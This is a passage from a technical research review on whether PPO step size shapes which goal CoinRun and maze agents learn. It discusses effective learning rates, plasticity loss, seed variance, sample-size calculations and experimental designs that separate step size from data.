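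A rough calculation shows how much this could matter over a training run. Suppose that a typical weight starts at 0.05 and that every update moves each weight by the full step size $\eta$, at right angles to the current weights. After $t$ updates, the typical weight's size is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + t\eta^2}$. The table compares one step with a weight of that size. The last row has roughly as many updates as one of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun runs.

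| Updates so far | Relative step at η = 0.0005 | Relative step at η = 0.0001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.20% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.71% | 0.20% | 3.6 |
| 290,000 | 0.18% | 0.14% | 1.3 |

By the end of training, a fivefold difference in the set learning rate leaves almost no difference in the effective rate. Real Adam steps are usually smaller than the set rate and not exactly perpendicular to the weights, so the effective rates would converge more slowly. Still, two agents with different step sizes may differ mainly in how they learn early on, when their policies are crude and their rollouts cover only part of the game.

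The same scaling affects the edge of stability. Doubling the weights of a scale-invariant network cuts its sharpness to a quarter, so the sharpness can fall below the limit of $2/\eta$ without any change in $\eta$.

### Networks without normalization

The formula is exact only where the scale of the weights has no effect on the output. In an output layer the scale usually does have an effect, even if the network uses normalization elsewhere.

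The original CoinRun network probably has no normalization layers. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained CoinRun agents on a convolutional network that has none by default. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) describes a constant learning rate without batch normalization as standard practice in reinforcement learning. The maze network that Brown and Young used has no normalization layers either. If Langosco and colleagues followed the same practice, their agent's effective rate did not follow the formula exactly.

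Growing weights can even have the opposite effect in such a network. In a stack of $L$ ReLU layers with no biases or normalization, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the outputs by $c^L$ and their gradients by $c^{L-1}$. With four layers and doubled weights, an Adam step of a given size changes the outputs roughly eight times as much, but only half as much relative to the new outputs. A policy's action probabilities depend on the absolute differences between its scores, so the same step size could become more disruptive as the weights grow.

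Lyle and colleagues observed both patterns. They trained a small network to memorize random labels for images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, then continued training the same network on new random labels, for 500 rounds in all. Without normalization, the gradients grew to unstable levels as the weights grew. In an otherwise identical network with normalization, the gradients shrank. Both networks performed worse on later tasks. When the researchers reset the norm of the normalized network's weights to its original value after each task, the network kept learning as well as a fresh one.

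### Normalize-and-Project

They turned this remedy into a general method called *Normalize-and-Project*. It inserts a normalization layer before each nonlinearity and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their original norm. The effective learning rate then follows the rate the experimenter sets, which makes the method useful as a control in experiments on step size.

Lyle and colleagues tested whether weight growth acts as a hidden learning-rate schedule by training pairs of normalized networks on CIFAR-10 with Adam. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights and trained on the same data, but only one had its weights rescaled. When the researchers adjusted the rescaled network's learning rate layer by layer to match the other's effective rate, the two learned identically, as the theory predicts. A single adjustment for the whole network gave nearly the same result. With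 no adjustment, the two differed slightly but visibly.

Normalize-and-Project made little difference on ordinary image tasks. Accuracy was 94.64 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.65 for the baseline, and 77.26 percent on ImageNet, compared with 77.08. The method made much more difference on Atari games, where the researchers used Rainbow, an agent descended from DQN. Holding the effective learning rate constant often made Rainbow worse, and in some games the agent failed to improve at all. The ordinary agents evidently relied on the decay in effective learning rate that their growing weights produced. When the researchers replaced it with an explicit decay from 0.0000625 to 0.000001, Normalize-and-Project did better across 57 games than Rainbow with or without normalization.

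Changing the end point of that decay often shifted when the agent improved. Lyle and colleagues suggest that agents may need a low enough rate to master some parts of a game. The effective rate can therefore influence what an agent has learned by a given time, although these experiments measured scores rather than goals.

In another test, agents played a sequence of ten Atari games twice. On the second pass, Normalize-and-Project agents learned about as well as freshly initialized networks, while standard Rainbow agents did poorly on every game. The researchers helped the agents by restarting the optimizer and its learning-rate schedule at each change of game, but a CoinRun agent gets no such restart when its own policy changes the data.

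### PPO on changing CoinRun levels

Juliani and Ash studied plasticity loss with PPO in CoinRun and a gridworld. They trained agents for ten rounds, starting with 100 levels, and changed the data between rounds in one of three ways: shuffling patches of the image, replacing the levels with 100 new ones, or adding 100 new levels to the existing ones. In each case they compared agents that kept their weights with agents that restarted from random weights every round, using five seeds.

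They report significant plasticity loss in CoinRun under all three kinds of change. Their published statistical tests are for the gridworld, where the results are less clear-cut. Agents that kept their weights did significantly worse than restarted agents when the image was shuffled (p = 0.04 on training levels and 0.02 on new ones). The p-values were 0.47 and 0.40 with replaced levels, and 0.38 and 0.26 with added levels. Five seeds may be too few to detect a moderate effect, but the significant gridworld results come from image shuffling, which no ordinary CoinRun agent experiences.

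The researchers also found that, across the remedies they tried in the gridworld, agents with larger weights and more dead units tended to lose more reward. When they considered five measures together, weight size predicted reward only on training levels, and the number of dead units predicted it only on new levels. These are correlations, and either could be a by-product of something else.

In CoinRun, the most effective remedies were layer normalization, a penalty that pulls weights toward their starting values, and a procedure that slightly shrinks the weights and adds a little noise after every update. All three affect how weight size influences learning, either by limiting the weights' growth or by making the signals inside the network independent of their size.

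Juliani and Ash kept the learning rate at 0.0005 throughout, the same as in Langosco and colleagues' original goal misgeneralization experiment. But they used minibatches of 64 game steps instead of 2,048, trained on far fewer levels, and measured reward rather than goals. Langosco and colleagues drew from the same 100,000 levels from start to finish, so only changes in the policy could shift the data.

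### Early data that leave a mark

A network can fit new data perfectly and still carry the effects of old data. Igl and colleagues showed this with an image classifier, which let them control the data completely. They trained it for 2,500 passes through CIFAR-10 and altered the data during the first 1,000. The last 1,500 passes used the full, correct dataset in every case.

| Alteration during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
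|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn on every pass and gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, kept the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Small dataset, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The final training errors are almost equal, but the test errors differ. Test error increased most when training started with a small dataset, much as an agent sees little of a game until its policy improves.

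Igl and colleagues attribute this to *legacy features*. A network tends to reuse features it has already learned if they are useful enough, even when better ones are available. They tested this by training networks on altered data for 700 passes, then on the full dataset for another 800. They measured how useful the early features were by training a simple classifier on them. Networks with nearly useless early features, which gave about 30 percent accuracy, recovered well, but those whose early features gave about 60 percent ended up noticeably worse. Dead units are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

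In CoinRun, a detector for the end wall could easily become a legacy feature because it is useful on every ordinary level. An agent that first encounters levels with the coin away from the wall late in training might therefore adjust its wall-seeking policy instead of building a new one around the coin.

To reduce the effect of old data in reinforcement learning, the researchers periodically trained a fresh network to imitate the current agent and then replaced the agent with it. This improved average performance on new levels in six Procgen games. In one of them, Climber, performance improved on new levels but not on the training levels. They left out CoinRun because earlier results showed that performance on new levels stopped improving after a short initial jump. One possible reason they give is that a very simple policy, such as running right and jumping, already does reasonably well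 there.

### Raising the effective rate again

If early features persist because later updates are too small to replace them, a higher learning rate late in training should help. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by *re-warming*, which means raising the effective learning rate again after it has fallen.

The experiments began with *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. A small transformer had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 117, having seen only 20 percent of the possible pairs. At a low learning rate, it fitted the training examples almost perfectly but did badly on the rest. Raising the rate to 0.01 made it learn the rule, even after several hundred thousand updates at the low rate, but raising it to 0.001 did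 not.

This is one of the closer parallels to CoinRun with α at zero, because the training data were fixed and a network that memorized them already got almost all of them right. The rate still determined whether the network moved on to a different solution in the time available. But the result doesn't establish which CoinRun goal would benefit from a higher rate, because running to the wall and going for the coin are both general rules that don't require memorizing levels. A high rate also wasn't always enough. After the researchers added normalization layers, the network learned the rule only when they also shrank the scaling factors inside those layers.

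They then trained image classifiers on 10, 50 or 100 percent of CIFAR-10 for 70 passes, followed by 70 passes on the whole dataset. They used five seeds and raised the learning rate again when they added the remaining images. With weight rescaling, the networks reached the same final accuracy regardless of how much data they had started with. Without it, networks that had started on less data remained less accurate. Their updates were about as large in absolute terms, but their weights had grown, and the updates changed their internal features less.

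The Atari results were mixed. For Rainbow agents that made one update every four game steps, repeated re-warming usually gave about the same final score as a single gradual decay. With re-warming, DQN agents that updated more often improved in several games but became unstable in others, such as Seaquest. Lyle and colleagues got large improvements by raising and lowering the rate ten times early in training and then keeping it low. High rates evidently help an agent discard old features, but they can also interfere with learning a precise policy.

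### Goals that persist through a second stage

Brown and Young provide the most direct evidence that early training can affect an agent's later goals. Their main analysis covers 108 maze agents. They trained 12 to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them on a second object to produce another 96. Each stage lasted 3 million game steps. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

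Goals from the first stage often persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither feature earned reward in the second stage. Existing preferences also inhibited new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages made a clear difference only when the two objects shared a feature.

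Brown and Young relate these patterns to plasticity loss, and to the tendency of features a network has already learned to suppress the learning of others. However, their own model of the agents' preferences reproduces the patterns without any decline in the ability to learn. The model, called *latent policy gradients*, represents each agent by ten hidden variables $h$. It assigns an object with features $\phi$ the value $\phi \cdot Sh$, where the matrix $S$ describes how readily agents learn each feature and which features they confuse. A simulated training stage raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a target, $1/\tau$. If the hidden variables start at $h_0$, they end at

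$$h = h_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot S h_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi .$$

The numerator is the gap between the target and the object's current value. If the agent already values the object because of an earlier stage, the gap is small and the agent learns little more about it. Suppose that the target is 2, all the variables start at zero, and the agent learns every feature equally well without confusing any of them. The formula then gives these values:

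| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The diamond keeps its value in the second row because nothing in the second stage lowers it. In the third row, the cross gets only half the value it would have had on its own, because the agent already assigns value to red. The model learns as easily in the second stage as in the first, but it has less left to learn. The real agents' training curves suggest something similar, since many agents' rewards dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered.

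The formula describes a completed stage of training and does not include step size. If training stopped earlier, an agent with smaller steps would have moved less toward the target. So in this model, step size can affect goals by leaving learning incomplete, but not by favoring one finished solution over another.

The model fits 298 agents with one shared set of 57 parameters. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing and 0.204 for a version that uses only the last stage. A version that uses both stages but not their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. An agent's goals therefore depended strongly on what it had trained on and only slightly on the order. Brown and Young did not vary the learning rate, so their results don't show whether a different rate would have made early goals more or less persistent.

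### How step size and early data become entangled

These results suggest that a larger step size could affect a CoinRun agent's goal in two opposite ways. It could make the agent settle on running right within the first few million game steps, while also making its weights grow quickly or leaving many of its units inactive. If later updates then had less effect, the agent would keep a goal it had formed from a narrow set of early rollouts. Alternatively, the larger step size could keep updates strong enough to replace those early features once the agent had seen more of the game. An agent trained with a smaller step size would learn a behavior more slowly but might also have more trouble unlearning it.

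The effect of growing weights depends partly on the network. With normalization, they weaken later updates, but without it they can make the policy change more abruptly. The rollouts also change in both cases, so the configured learning rate is only a rough guide to how strongly an agent was learning when it acquired its goal.

Plasticity also complicates the distinction between direct and data-mediated effects. Suppose two agents with different step sizes learn different goals from the same recorded sequence of rollouts. This direct effect of step size could arise because one agent's weights grew faster, so the later rollouts influenced it less. The two agents might have learned the same goal if they had been shown the same rollouts in random order.

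## Seeds, stopping points and competence

Agents trained at the same step size can end up with different goals, because chance affects how each one learns. A difference between agents trained at different step sizes is evidence of a step-size effect only if it exceeds this variation and the agents are otherwise comparable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured the variation most thoroughly, training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and testing them on more than 10 million episodes.

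### The same training with different seeds

They started from Langosco and colleagues' second maze experiment, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. That test was flawed because the game shrinks each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it. The shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20 percent of the time, so the agent often had no line to choose.

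Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore gave the objects pure colours and used a small maze of fixed size with no dead ends. These changes also cut a training run from about 40 GPU-hours to about 40 GPU-minutes. They tested their 100 yellow-line agents, which differed only in seed, on the same 1,000 new levels. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, so they treated an agent that reached one object first on 80 percent of levels as fully preferring that object.

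Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, and several competent ones had no preference. When the line was green, the same agents split between line and gem. How much goals seem to vary across seeds therefore depends on the test. A comparison of learning rates might find no difference with a red line but a clear difference with a green one.

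The disagreement comes mostly from how the game encodes colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called the red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel and earn the same reward. An agent that uses the green channel will later respond to a green line, and one that uses the red channel will go for the gem. The maze's background textures are unevenly spread across the channels, which probably explains why the red line didn't divide the agents in the same way. With 100 new agents and black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

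Colour channels don't fully explain which object an agent chooses. If they did, an agent's choice between a red and a green line should predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem, but the first choice accounted for only 56 percent of the variation in the second. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel carries any information. The researchers expected no misgeneralization and could not explain why the agents split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

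In the largest batch, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005 to 1.1 percent, and a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-512 outcome at least once requires about 1,500 runs. The researchers list a dozen outliers of various kinds across their batches, so a small sweep could easily produce an odd agent at one learning rate and not at another.

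### How many agents per learning rate

Suppose that 60 percent of agents prefer the proxy at every learning rate, so the learning rate has no effect. Someone who trains one agent at each of two learning rates will still find a difference between them 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the two agents agree, that would not rule out an effect either.

Results from a handful of agents can also mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, that differed only in their seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves, and a statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.0016. Langosco and colleagues' statement that the failure was consistent across several seeds also leaves its true rate uncertain. If five out of five agents had run past the coin, the rate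 could still plausibly be as low as 55 percent.

To plan a proper comparison, one has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. Take invented rates of 60 and 75 percent, a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that isn't there (the significance level), and an 80 percent chance of finding one that is (the power). The number of agents needed at each learning rate is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.25\big]}{(0.75 - 0.60)^2} \approx 149.$$

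| Share preferring the proxy at the two learning rates | Agents per learning rate | GPU-hours in total, at 30 hours a run | GPU-hours in total, at 40 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 29 | 1,700 | 40 |
| 60% and 75% | 149 | 8,900 | 200 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,468 | 88,000 | 2,000 |

One of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun runs takes 30 GPU-hours, and a run in the simplified maze takes 40 GPU-minutes. With only ten agents per learning rate, the chance of detecting the difference between 60 and 75 percent is roughly one in ten, so a null result would mean very little. Testing five learning rates takes still more compute because there are ten pairs to compare. Holding the overall risk of a false alarm to 5 percent then requires about 253 agents per rate, for a total of about 840 GPU-hours in the simplified maze or 38,000 in CoinRun.

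Testing agents on more levels can't make up for training too few of them. Brown and Young tested each agent often enough to measure its preferences well, but they trained each one with a single seed, which they list as a limitation. They suggest that the symmetries among their many training sequences serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. That works for their question, since many agents provide evidence about each pattern, but it would not help compare two learning rates on one sequence.

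Using the same seeds at both learning rates would give each pair of agents the same starting weights and levels. If those largely determine the goal, the number of pairs needed could fall to about a third of 149. But the agents collect different data from the second batch onward, so the reduction may be small.

The choice of statistical test also matters. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds determines the risks of false positives and false negatives, and warns that the calculated risks can be wrong when the data violate a test's assumptions. Reinforcement-learning results often violate them. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024), which used 200 seeds per setting, notes that scores at fixed settings are often skewed or form several clusters. Goals may cluster even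 more sharply. If half the agents seek the coin and half the wall, their average behavior describes none of them. Counting the agents that pursue each goal avoids this problem, but it requires a cut-off and a separate category for agents with no preference.

### What "everything else equal" can mean

Even with enough seeds, a researcher must decide when to stop training. Giving every agent the same number of game steps shows what would happen if a developer changed the learning rate and kept the training budget, but agents with lower learning rates may have learned less.

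*Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a study of air traffic control for urban aircraft, trained PPO agents at three learning rates. At 0.0001 the reward swung widely. At 0.000001 training was stable but needed many more iterations to approach a comparable score, so the study used the rate in between. If the agents had been compared after equal training, the slowest learners would have looked worse than they eventually became.

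A researcher could instead stop each agent when it reaches a given training reward. The agents are then about equally good at the game, but they have seen different amounts of data, and some may never reach the target. If α is 10 percent and an agent pursuing the proxy earns nothing on the distinguishing levels, it can't score above 90 percent of the maximum. A target of 95 percent would exclude every such agent, whatever its learning rate, and the experiment would find no effect of step size on goals. Matching agents on their reward in ordinary levels is safer, because pursuing either goal earns reward there.

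Matching on distance asks whether larger steps change the path of learning or only the speed along it. Suppose that agents at 0.0005 and 0.0001 follow the same path, the first five times as fast. Early on this path half of them prefer the proxy, and later 80 percent do. After 200 million game steps, the slower agents are where the faster ones were after 40 million. The results might then be:

| Comparison | Agents at 0.0005 | Agents at 0.0001 | Difference |
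|---|---|---|---|
| Both after 200 million steps | 80% prefer the proxy | 50% | 30 points |
| After 40 million and 200 million steps | 50% | 50% | None |
| After 200 million and 1 billion steps | 80% | 80% | None |

The 30-point difference is real and would matter to a developer with a fixed budget, but it would disappear with longer training. It is therefore not evidence that the optimizer makes one final solution more likely than another.

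How far a policy moves during training is hard to define. The learning rate times the number of updates is only a rough measure, since the effective rate drifts. One could instead add up how much the action probabilities change at each update, on a fixed set of images. But that total can be large for a policy that oscillates with little net change, and larger steps tend to produce more oscillation. The net change since the start of training avoids that problem but misses changes that were later reversed.

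Researchers needn't commit to one of these criteria in advance. If they save each agent at regular intervals and test its goal each time, they can plot the same runs against game steps, ordinary-level reward and distance. Published tuning studies usually reduce a run to one number. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, averaged each agent's score over all of training, deliberately favouring fast learners. A learning rate chosen this way may not produce the best finished agent, let alone one with a typical goal.

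Saved agents are harder to compare when the learning rate falls on a schedule. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) describes PPO agents that learn to choose prompting steps for a language model, with a learning rate that rises briefly and then falls steadily from 0.0005 to 0.000001. Doubling the length of training made agents collapse on several tasks, and the researchers suspect that the rate fell too slowly over the longer run. Under such a schedule, an agent halfway through a long run has had the same amount of experience as an agent that has finished a run half as long, but it has trained at higher rates.

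### Settings that interact with the learning rate

A comparison of step sizes also has to either fix the other hyperparameters or adjust them, and the result may depend on that choice. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robotics tasks to study over 50 design choices. They found that the learning rate had a very strong influence on performance. They varied it in every group of experiments because they suspected that it interacts with many other choices. They warn that changing one setting while holding related ones fixed "may be misleading".

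Batch size is the best understood case. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) studied it in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, using the Procgen games, including CoinRun, and the same default learning rate as Langosco and colleagues. If the batch size is divided by $c$, the learning rate must also be divided by $c$ for plain gradient descent to behave as before, but only by $\sqrt{c}$ for Adam. Smaller batches make the gradients noisier, and Adam divides by the gradients' typical size, which includes the noise, so it makes part of the adjustment automatically.

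This rule changes how the published learning rates compare. Langosco and colleagues' minibatches were 32 times larger than Brown and Young's. By the square-root rule, Brown and Young's rate of 0.0001 corresponds to

$$0.0001 \times \sqrt{32} \approx 0.00057$$

at the larger size, which is close to Langosco and colleagues' 0.0005. The rule is meant for one task at a time and fails for large batches, so this is only a rough conversion, but it shows how little the bare number says.

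In PPO, changing the learning rate can't fully compensate for a change in batch size. With larger batches of rollouts, the clip limits changes relative to the same earlier policy for longer, which restricts learning more. Hilton and colleagues solved this in an algorithm related to PPO by comparing the current policy with a moving average of recent ones. They could then reduce the number of parallel copies of the game from 256 to one with hardly any change in the final score. When they didn't adjust Adam's step size, training at the smallest batch sizes became highly unstable.

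The number of passes over each batch matters for a similar reason, since more passes mean more updates on the same data. In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, eight passes worked best and ten made training unstable on some tasks. Gradually widening the clip range from 0.15 to 0.3 also made results much less sensitive to the seed. The variation between seeds can therefore change with the training settings. If it differs between two learning rates, a number of seeds chosen for one may be too small for the other.

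An optimizer's step size depends on momentum as well as learning rate. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that adding momentum of 0.9 to RMSProp makes its steps about ten times larger. An RMSProp agent with that momentum and a learning rate of 0.0001 would therefore take larger steps than one with no momentum and a rate of 0.0005.

The effect of a training setting can reverse depending on other conditions. Song, Du and Jackson (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, varied the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, in an artificial environment. Weighting later rewards more heavily improved performance on new starting states when the environment was noisy and worsened it when there was no noise. In CoinRun, they found that making the agent's actions more random narrowed the range of batch sizes that worked. If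 the learning rate behaves like the discount factor, raising it could make the agent more likely to pursue the coin at one batch size and the wall at another.

The best setting also varies between tasks. In a study with over 4.3 million runs, Adkins and colleagues tested PPO at 625 combinations of settings. One combination did very well on HalfCheetah and poorly on Swimmer, both of which are simulated bodies. They also gave the actor and the critic separate step sizes. Langosco and colleagues list a single step size for both, so varying it could not show whether the actor's steps or the critic's had changed the goal.

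The evidence is mixed. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) found that the default learning rate generally remained best for PPO as batch size increased, and that the differences between rates were not significant. The interaction between learning rate and batch size may therefore be weak over a moderate range, at least for reward, though two settings with equal rewards could still produce different goals.

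*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends changing one setting per run. This is the right design for finding out why a run failed, and for predicting what happens when a developer changes only the learning rate. To learn whether the effect holds more generally, a researcher has to vary the other settings too, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did. Estimating the average effect this way needn't take more agents, because the 149 at each learning rate can be spread over several batch sizes. Detecting a 15-point change in the effect from one batch size to another takes about four times as many agents, or roughly 800 GPU-hours in the simplified maze.

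The narrow range of usable learning rates also limits what a sweep can show. According to the same guide, the safe range for a language model with 14 billion parameters is 0.0000005 to 0.000001, and a rate of 0.00001 makes small models collapse. A sweep within that twofold range may miss an effect that a wider sweep would reveal, but a wider sweep may produce agents too incompetent to have a recognizable goal.

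### Comparing only the competent agents

Discarding the agents that can't play, because goal misgeneralization requires competence, can bias a comparison of step sizes. If step size affects which agents become competent, the remaining groups differ in more than their step size.

The table gives two invented cases with 100 agents at each learning rate. The low-rate agents are the same in both. An agent "leans" toward a goal if it tends to head that way, even if it usually dies before arriving.

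| Agents | Competent, seek the end | Competent, seek the coin | Incompetent, lean to the end | Incompetent, lean to the coin | Seek the end, among competent agents | Seek or lean to the end, among all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate, both cases | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| High rate, first case | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| High rate, second case | 42 | 28 | 0 | 30 | 60% | 42% |

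In the first case, the learning rate does not affect which direction agents favour. Reaching coins in awkward places takes more skill than running right, and larger steps prevent 20 of the coin-seekers from acquiring that skill. The proxy rate among competent agents therefore rises from 60 to 75 percent, a difference that would be significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.03). In the second case, the higher rate turns 18 agents toward the coin but also makes 30 coin-seekers incompetent, so the proxy rate among competent agents does not change. Training more agents would not correct either result, because the bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

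Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line. Only the agents that preferred the red line lost some of their competence. Excluding the less competent agents would therefore have made the preference for green look more common than it was.

Selection can also enter less visibly, through the choice of which runs to report. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* notes that it is not uncommon for researchers to report only their best few runs. Shah and colleagues dropped the best and worst of their ten Monster Gridworld runs, which is harmless for showing that a failure exists but would be risky in a comparison of learning rates. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical statistics. If analysts report a complex model only when it passes a check,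 and otherwise use a simpler one, the confidence intervals they report for the complex model are wrong more often than they should be, even though the procedure as a whole stays approximately valid.

The remedy is to report goal and competence together for every run. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this by plotting each agent as a point, with its preference on one axis and its average episode length on the other. They note that an agent that plays perfectly on most levels but gets stuck on the rest could have a mean length of 200 and a median of 4, so it would fail a competence test based on the mean but pass one based on the median. Publishing the full distribution of episode lengths lets readers apply their own threshold.

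Brown and Young recorded which object an agent reached first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured rewards for both the intended goal and the proxy on the same distinguishing levels, as well as performance on ordinary levels. An agent that scores high on the proxy in the distinguishing levels must be competent in them. Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on the test levels, so their two rates can't be combined into one table of outcomes.

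Some agents will fail too early to show which goal they lean toward, but a researcher can still give a range for the proxy rate. If none of the incompetent agents showed a leaning, the proxy rate at the higher learning rate would lie between 60 and 80 percent in the first case and between 42 and 72 percent in the second. Both ranges include the 60 percent found at the lower learning rate, so neither experiment would establish that step size affects the goal.

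## Experiments that could separate step size from data

An ordinary learning-rate sweep with enough seeds measures the total effect of step size on the learned goal. To find out how much of that effect comes from the optimizer itself, an experimenter must also control the data, the agent's history or the drift in the effective learning rate.

| Design | What stays the same | What it estimates | Main risk |
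|---|---|---|---|
| Several learning rates on one dataset | Every training example | Direct effect on that dataset | Learners play badly outside the recorded situations |
| Passive learner | The stream of batches, in order | Direct effect on one agent's history | Passive learners often fail at any rate |
| Crossed step sizes | Each stream, for learners at both rates | Direct effect, data-mediated effect and their interaction | The total may have no unique split |
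| Switch at a checkpoint | Weights and experience up to the switch | Total effect of the later step size | The goal may already be settled |
| Constant effective rate | The size of the weights | Effect of step size without drift | The method alters the network, and the data still vary |

### Several learning rates on one dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of play and never acts during training. If agents train on the same record with several different step sizes, any difference in their goals beyond seed variation is a direct effect of step size for that dataset.

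Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, came close to running this experiment. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, using the same learning rate as Langosco and colleagues (0.0005), and recorded a million steps of play by a fully trained agent. They then compared six offline methods. *Behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict the recorded agent's actions, did best on new CoinRun levels, scoring 8.26 out of 10 compared with 9.48 on the training levels.

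The tuning sweep for these methods tried learning rates of 0.005, 0.0005, 0.0001 and 0.00006, and 0.0005 was chosen based on the average score across all 16 games. The sweep used only ordinary levels, so it can't show which goals the networks learned. But the data and code are public, so repeating the CoinRun part of the sweep and testing the networks with the coin moved would take little work as a first experiment.

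Such a sweep could still mislead, because a small difference in accuracy between two learning rates could become a large difference in competence. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation missing from the recording, where it makes more mistakes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound on these errors that grows with the square of the episode length, whereas the bound for a policy trained on the situations its own actions lead to grows linearly. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, and ignoring constants, the two bounds are 10 and 0.1.

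The results also depend on which recorded data is used. When Mediratta and colleagues sampled episodes from a PPO agent's entire training log, every method did badly even on the training levels, with up to 10 million steps of data. The full log is closer to what an online agent learns from, but random sampling loses the order of events.

Cloning has a further problem when α is above zero, because the recorded actions then show which goal the agent was pursuing. Policies cloned from an agent that runs past the coin will tend to run past it at any learning rate, since they learn to predict that behaviour. Cloning is most informative at α = 0, where the recorded actions fit both goals.

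Many of the other offline methods learn from rewards but are *pessimistic*: they assign low values to actions the recording doesn't contain. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, proved that even extreme pessimism can be harmless if it respects the symmetries of the task, and that milder pessimism can do more damage if it breaks them. Whether a learner's pessimism respects those symmetries depends on what the dataset covers. If the recorded agent always runs right, the dataset contains few other moves, so a pessimistic learner might head for the wall at every step size.

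### Passive learners

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) introduced *tandem learning* in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An active agent plays and learns as usual, while a passive agent with the same architecture trains on the same batches in the same order but has no influence on the play. They modelled the design on a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals saw the same things, but only the one that controlled where the pair went learned to see properly.

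To study step size, an experimenter would give the passive agent a different learning rate. Ostrovski and colleagues recommend tandem learning for this kind of question because the data change over time, as they do in ordinary training, but don't depend on the learner under study. Their example used a different learning algorithm, and they did not vary the learning rate.

The difficulty is that passive agents often fail even when only their starting weights differ from the active agent's. Across 57 Atari games, passive agents trained with Double DQN generally did much worse than their active partners. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of situations on average.

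For example, an active agent that has learned to jump over a pit would almost never walk into it, so its data would contain little about walking at that spot. The passive agent would have to extrapolate and may overestimate the value of walking. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would walk into the pit, lose the reward and correct itself. The passive agent would never get that correction during training, so it would fall in whenever someone tested it.

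Several of the experiments support this explanation. Passive agents did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions, which gave them more data on other actions. In a forked version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from that agent's continued play, but its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. Performance also collapsed when the passive network only had to predict the returns in the data. Its predictions became accurate for common actions but not for rare ones. Switching from RMSProp to Adam improved both agents, but the passive agent still did worse than the active one.

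When passive agents generated 10 to 20 percent of their own data, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50 percent it disappeared. But a learner's own data depend on its step size, so this remedy lets step size affect the data again, which the design is meant to prevent. An experimenter would first have to check that passive learners can play at the active agent's learning rate. If they can't, a failure at another rate wouldn't be evidence about step size.

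### Why PPO cannot simply use another agent's data

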